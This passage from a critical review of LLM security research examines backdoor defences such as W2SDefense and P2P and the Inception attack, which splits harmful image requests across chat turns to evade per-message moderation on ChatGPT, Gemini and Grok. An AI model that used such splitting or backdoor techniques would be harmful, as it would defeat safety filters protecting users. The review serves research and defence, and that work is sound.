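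Against ProAttack, attack success fell to 10.67% on LLaMA3 and 4.95% on Vicuna, but only from 100% to 33.66% on Qwen2.5. The paper's "before" figures for LLaMA3 and Vicuna, including clean accuracy, are identical to those for the rare-word attack and may be a copying error. In the test of different Qwen2.5 sizes, the column for the 7-billion-parameter model also contains LLaMA3's results. The real Qwen2.5-7B figure, 7.04%, still supports the claim that attack success stays below 10% at every size tested.

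Other defences sometimes did as well or better against rare words on SST-2. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which needs no training, cut the attack success rate on LLaMA3 to 3.85%. PSIM cut it to 0.66% on Qwen2.5 but only to 15.18% on LLaMA3. W2SDefense had the advantage of keeping it below 8% on all three models.

### What the large model adds

W2SDefense requires access to the model's parameters, clean training data and a teacher without a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues assume that defenders can download a clean BERT or GPT-2 from an official source. That is reasonable, but a defender who trusts official sources could often download the large model from one too. The defence is more useful when the only available version of the large model comes from a third party, for instance one adapted to a specialised field.

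A defender with clean data and a clean BERT already has a working classifier and could use that instead. The paper doesn't report the teacher's accuracy, but the PSIM experiments give a rough idea of what a larger model adds. On SST-2, an unpoisoned BERT-large reached 92.99% accuracy with full fine-tuning, and LLaMA reached 95.99% with LoRA. The larger model made about 43% fewer mistakes, which could justify using it for some purposes but not others.

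W2SDefense seems to preserve that advantage, since the defended LLaMA3 models were about 96% accurate on SST-2. The case for using the large model is stronger in tasks such as summarising, which BERT can't do by itself. For those tasks, the teacher was a smaller model with the same architecture as the student, so the defender also has to find a trustworthy generative model.

### The information-bottleneck argument

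Zhao and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence with the information bottleneck, a theory of learning that Naftali Tishby and others developed. According to the theory, a model should turn its input X into internal features X̂ that minimise

I(X; X̂) − β·I(X̂; Y)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and Y is the output. The first term penalises features that retain needless detail from the input. The second rewards features that help predict the answer, and β sets the balance between them.

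The theory gives a sensible account of why correct labels make a backdoor hard to plant. A trigger in an obviously positive review adds almost no information about the label, so the model can discard it. But the formula doesn't include how many parameters the training may change, so the same reasoning would also apply to full fine-tuning, which planted the same backdoor 99.23% of the time.

It is less helpful for explaining how backdoors are removed. Zhao and colleagues state that W2SDefense increases the mutual information between the student's features and the output. They don't measure this, and their inequality doesn't include the trigger. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* pairs a nearly identical inequality with the claim that a poisoned teacher strengthens a backdoor, so the argument fits both outcomes and can't explain either.

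The number of trainable parameters does not fully explain the results either. The W2SDefense experiments used LoRA with a rank of 512. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training about 4.2 million parameters, a quarter as many as the matrix contains. After ordinary LoRA at that rank, the rare-word attack on LLaMA3 still had a success rate of 99.78%. In the same comparison, what appears to be full fine-tuning cut the success rate to 7.37% on LLaMA3 but left it at 80.74% on Qwen2.5.

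A more informative experiment removed parts of the loss. With a fixed-sentence trigger on LLaMA3, training on correct labels alone left attack success at 99.89%. Adding distillation lowered it to 84.27%, while adding feature alignment instead lowered it to 5.39%. Using all three parts gave 9.13%. On Qwen2.5, however, adding distillation to labels and alignment lowered attack success from 32.56% to 10.89%.

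Most of the effect therefore comes from feature alignment. The training data contains no triggers, so the student gets no examples of how the teacher responds to them. Pulling the student's features towards the teacher's most likely changes them enough to break the link between trigger and label. A control experiment using clean data with a poisoned or unrelated teacher would show whether the teacher needs to be clean or only different from the student.

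### P2P and UniFLE

P2P (Poison-to-Poison) is a defence for people who have to train on data they don't trust. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor that leads the model to a new set of labels. In a film-review task with the labels 0 for negative and 1 for positive, the defender adds a chosen prompt to 20% to 30% of the training samples and relabels them 2 and 3. After training, the defender adds the same prompt to every input and accepts only 2 or 3 as an answer. An attacker's trigger that pulls the model towards 0 then has much less effect. For tasks with free-text answers, the defender adds a new prefix to the answer instead of changing a label.

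On SST-2, P2P cut ProAttack's success rate on Qwen-3 from 100% to 0.33%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Results on CR were weaker, with attack success rates between 2.72% and 19.73% depending on the model and attack. On mathematics problems, P2P reduced attack success rates from 85–94% to below 1%. Zhao and colleagues say that attack success should approach zero as training continues, but the CR results fall well short of that.

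P2P removes two earlier limits, since it needs no clean teacher and, unlike PSIM, works on more than classification. However, the paper tests it only against poisoned training data, not against a downloaded model that already has a backdoor. It also isn't clear where the relabelled samples should come from. The paper describes them in one place as generated by a model or collected online, but the algorithm draws them from the suspect dataset. Some would then contain the attacker's trigger, which P2P would link to one of the new labels. The authors list the relabelled samples as a possible security risk.

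Luu's home page also lists UniFLE, or *Uniform Fusion of Multiple LoRA Experts*, which *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* accepted in January 2026. As the title indicates, it defends a model by fusing several LoRA modules uniformly. In the simplest form, averaging four modules gives each a quarter of its original weight, which weakens a backdoor in one of them. Averaging would not weaken a backdoor in the frozen base model.

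Evidence on fusion in general is mixed. According to *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, averaging gives reasonable protection when several related models are available but works less well with only a few. In the W2SDefense comparison, merging models cut the rare-word attack's success rate to 10.56% on Vicuna, but the rate was still 58.97% on LLaMA3 and 86.58% on Qwen2.5.

### Removing backdoors in other settings

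Work by other groups also suggests that training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, poisoned a FLAN-T5-large model through correctly labelled SST-2 reviews. The attack succeeded 99.56% of the time before further training, and 65.13% after training on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews or 58.55% after the same number of Amazon reviews. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that the choice of clean text made a large difference.

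Newer defences try to avoid some of these requirements. *DUP*, which Hu, Ding and colleagues wrote with Shuai Zhao but without Luu, criticises methods such as W2SDefense that need full retraining or extra clean models. It uses detection to guide the unlearning instead. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) addresses the case where the downloaded LoRA module is itself poisoned.

The PSIM and W2SDefense papers planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, so they don't show whether either defence would work against a backdoor from a model's initial training. Such a backdoor would be a harder test. One made an agent run an attacker's commands and survived all later clean training.

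## Jailbreaks of image generators and reasoning models

Luu has also co-written work on jailbreaks, which need no planted backdoor. In the main paper, *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that text-to-image systems' memory of earlier messages helps attackers get past filters that check one message at a time. The first author is Shiqian Zhao, not the Shuai Zhao of the backdoor papers. An early version, titled *Inception* after the attack, appeared in April 2025, and USENIX Security, a leading security conference, published the final paper in August 2026.

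### From message to picture

In a commercial image generator, the user types into a chat window and a chat model keeps track of the conversation. A request to make the sky darker then applies to the picture already on the screen. The system turns the conversation into a prompt for an image model, usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. One safety filter checks what the user types, and another checks the finished picture. Zhao and colleagues write the whole process as

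I = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q))))

Q is the series of messages, F_in the input filter, Mem the memory, M the image model, F_out the output filter and I the resulting image. The innermost step comes first, so the input filter checks the messages before the memory combines them. The result can have a meaning that no single message had, and no filter in this design checks the combined prompt.

The formal argument treats harmfulness as a quantity. Suppose a request has a harmfulness of 1.2 and the filter blocks any message above 0.5. If an attacker spreads the request evenly over three messages, each has a harmfulness of 0.4 and passes. The authors concede that harm never divides so evenly. The argument also assumes that the request keeps its meaning when the memory recombines the pieces, but in some of their failed attempts that meaning was lost. In one, repeated summarising softened a request for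 a violent scene until the picture showed no physical violence.

Attacks that build up over a conversation already existed for text chat models. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes one called Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request through innocuous ones. Many such attacks surround the request with a story or a role, which works less well on an image model because the extra text changes the picture.

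### Results on the test system

Companies' APIs for image models treated each request separately, so Zhao and colleagues built their own system with a memory, VisionFlow. It used the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate images, OpenAI's text moderator to filter inputs, and OpenAI's image moderator to filter outputs. The harmful requests came from two existing sets, VBCDE (100 prompts) and UnsafeDiff (30 prompts), both of which include violence, sexual content and illegal activity.

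The table gives the attack success rate, here the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe image. The authors adapted Chain-of-Attack, a multi-turn attack on chat models. The other earlier attacks put everything into one message.

| Attack | VBCDE | UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Chain-of-Attack | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| DACA | 9.7 | 16.7 |
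| SneakyPrompt | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| Inception | 32.3 | 28.7 |

The abstract gives Inception's lead as 20 points, which is correct for VBCDE, but the lead on UnsafeDiff is 12 points. On 1,000 prompts from a larger set, Inception succeeded 26.8% of the time and DACA 9.2%, so the advantage isn't limited to the two small sets. Some of it may come from feedback, because Inception responds to refusals, while Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and DACA prepare their prompts without contacting the target system. SneakyPrompt also uses feedback, but it needed about 34 queries per prompt on VBCDE, compared with 12 for Inception.

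Success fell from 28.7% to 16.7% when each UnsafeDiff request was rewritten and sent as a single message, which is the best evidence that the conversation itself matters. The set has only 30 prompts, so that is a difference of between three and four prompts on average, and smaller gaps on UnsafeDiff deserve little weight.

The paper's claims about types of memory are less well supported. VisionFlow can keep the full conversation, have a language model summarise it, or retrieve only the earlier messages most relevant to the current one. According to Zhao and colleagues, DALL·E 3 used summaries. They conclude that better memory makes a system easier to jailbreak, citing a success rate of 40% on UnsafeDiff with the full conversation and 30% with summaries. But in their main results they report 28.7% for what appears to be the same full-conversation test.

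When the researchers reused successful prompts, the order reversed, and summaries had a rate of 25.7% compared with 21.3% for the full conversation. Retrieval had the lowest rate at 18.0%, even though it preserved the meaning of UnsafeDiff requests better than summaries did by one of the paper's two measures. The attack worked with all three kinds of memory.

### What counted as an unsafe image

To identify unsafe images, GPT-4o labelled each one appropriate or inappropriate under a written definition. The definition of sexual content covers suggestive images and "adult themes" as well as explicit pornography. The success rate therefore counts a graphic picture and a mildly suggestive one equally, and the paper has no scale of severity.

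To check GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge, three authors labelled a separate set of images by hand. GPT-4o flagged 93.7% of the unsafe images and none of the safe ones. However, the safe images came from prompts about subjects like landscapes, animals and food, which are easy to tell from violence or pornography. The three also discarded every image they disagreed on, including one that GPT-4o had flagged as unsafe, which looked like harassment to two of them and intimacy to the third.

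Jailbreaks often produce borderline pictures of this kind, because the attack has to soften the request to get it through. The perfect score on safe images is therefore weak evidence of how many of the attack's successes a person would call harmful. The same judge scored every attack, so this uncertainty affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between attacks.

### Checking the whole conversation

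Filters on the finished picture, which shows the whole request at once, stopped more attacks than filters on the text, which check the request in pieces. On UnsafeDiff, Inception succeeded 45.3% of the time on average against a text filter alone, 34.6% against an image filter alone and 33.6% against both. Its lowest success rate, 22.7%, was against LlavaGuard, a single image filter that did better than any of the seven pairs of filters.

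An obvious defence is to check the text after the memory has combined the pieces. Zhao and colleagues tested a memory scanner that does this by applying OpenAI's moderation model to the stored conversation, its summary or the retrieved messages. They also tested having a model caption the finished picture and a text moderator check the caption. The table shows Inception's success rate, in percent, with each defence.

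| Filters in use | VBCDE | UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text and image moderators | 32.3 | 28.7 |
| Both moderators and the memory scanner | 27.7 | 21.3 |
| Text moderator and caption check | 41.7 | 36.0 |
| Both moderators and caption check | 26.7 | 24.7 |

The paper describes the memory scanner as the most effective defence, but adding the caption check worked slightly better on VBCDE. Checking captions worked poorly as a replacement for the image moderator but helped modestly when used with it.

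The scanner's small effect casts some doubt on the paper's main argument. If attacks succeeded mainly because no filter checked the combined text, a filter that does check it should stop most of them, yet roughly three-quarters or more still worked. Zhao and colleagues explain that the stored text never returns to the original wording. It describes the scene indirectly, and the moderator doesn't recognise even the complete description as harmful. The weakness therefore lies as much in how the moderator judges indirect language as in the memory. A more capable model might do better on the same conversation, but the researchers did not test one.

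They also tested a check based on perplexity, the measure ONION uses, expecting a request split into fragments to read unnaturally. But people who refine a picture over several messages also write in fragments. At one threshold, the check flagged harmless requests about as often as harmful ones, or more often. At a higher threshold, it missed more than 80% of the harmful ones.

The paper gives no false-alarm rates for the memory scanner or the caption check, so their effect on ordinary users is unknown. It does report that the attacker needed about two extra queries per prompt on VBCDE with the scanner. A company would also need to know how often the scanner refuses someone who is only adjusting a picture, and how much delay the extra check adds. The same information is missing for LlavaGuard, which may achieve its low rate partly by blocking harmless pictures.

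Related work on text chat models has moved towards checking whole conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* argues that a detector must consider the dialogue history, because a single prompt can't reveal intent that an attacker has spread across several turns. *D-Judge* (2026) compares filters for single messages with methods that keep a running estimate of risk. It suggests that blocking individual turns after detecting bad intent isn't enough, and proposes rewriting the chat model's replies while preserving their meaning. This rewriting may be harder to apply to image generators, whose harmful output is a picture.

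### Commercial systems in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues also tested three commercial services with the prompts they had produced on VisionFlow. The table compares Inception's success rates, in percent, with those of the two earlier attacks they tested there.

| Service | Chain-of-Attack | SneakyPrompt | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 9.3 | 18.7 | 48.0 |
| Imagen, through Gemini | 12.0 | 21.7 | 52.3 |
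| Aurora, through Grok | 17.7 | 27.3 | 56.7 |

Oddly, all three attacks did better on the commercial services than on VisionFlow, the researchers' own system. This may be because the researchers sent the services only prompts that had already worked on VisionFlow. They don't say how many prompts they sent or how they chose them, so the 48.0% may not be the share of all harmful requests that would have succeeded.

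The label "DALL·E 3" is also doubtful. The paper reports accessing it through ChatGPT 5, but OpenAI had replaced DALL·E as ChatGPT's standard image generator in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*, DALL·E remained available only through a separate option. The tests used either that option or the newer generator under the old name. The difference matters because the newer generator is part of the chat model itself, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explains, so it may not use a summary in the way the paper assumes.

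DALL·E 3 is no longer a current target. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set the model's shutdown for May 12, 2026, three months before the paper appeared at USENIX Security.

OpenAI's later safeguards resemble some of the paper's defences. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks requests before they reach the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about safety policy, then checks all text and images that go into the generator, as well as the finished picture. If the chat model has already combined several messages into one prompt, this second check would cover the combined meaning, much as the memory scanner does.

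In OpenAI's own test, 1.09% of prompts designed to produce forbidden images led to an unsafe image that the safeguards would have let through. The rate was 1.41% for a second version of the model and 1.64% for the previous generation, but the differences were not statistically significant. These low rates don't show that Inception has stopped working, because OpenAI used different prompts, judged the images by its own policies, and reported no test of attacks spread over several messages in the card. There, OpenAI describes reviewing whole conversations only for biological misuse. OpenAI has since released a newer generator, announced in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) on November 4.

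Before publication, Zhao and colleagues sent their findings, steps for reproducing them and suggested defences to the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The paper mentions no reply, so it's unclear whether any of the later safeguards were a response to this disclosure. They put the successful prompts and pictures behind a password but released the attack code, which limits the protection the password provides.

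The publications from 2024 onwards that Luu selects for the home page include no other paper on jailbreaking image generators.

### Reasoning models and safer answers

*Three Minds, One Legend*, a May 2025 paper that Luu co-wrote, reported that stronger reasoning can make a language model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

An earlier paper on Luu's home page, *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*, presented at EMNLP in 2024, aims at safer answers to ordinary questions. Do Xuan Long and colleagues had a model draft answers as several different experts and then merge them. For a question about diet, the experts might be a nutritionist, a doctor and a sports coach. The researchers reported that the merged answers were more truthful and less toxic than those the model gave as a single expert.

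Merging can correct a mistake that appears in only one draft, but all the drafts come from the same model, so it can't be relied on to remove an error they share. The results also come from the chat models of 2024. Current reasoning models often weigh several answers before replying, so merging might add less to them. Lower toxicity scores on ordinary questions also don't show that the method would resist a jailbreak, where the user is trying to get a harmful answer.
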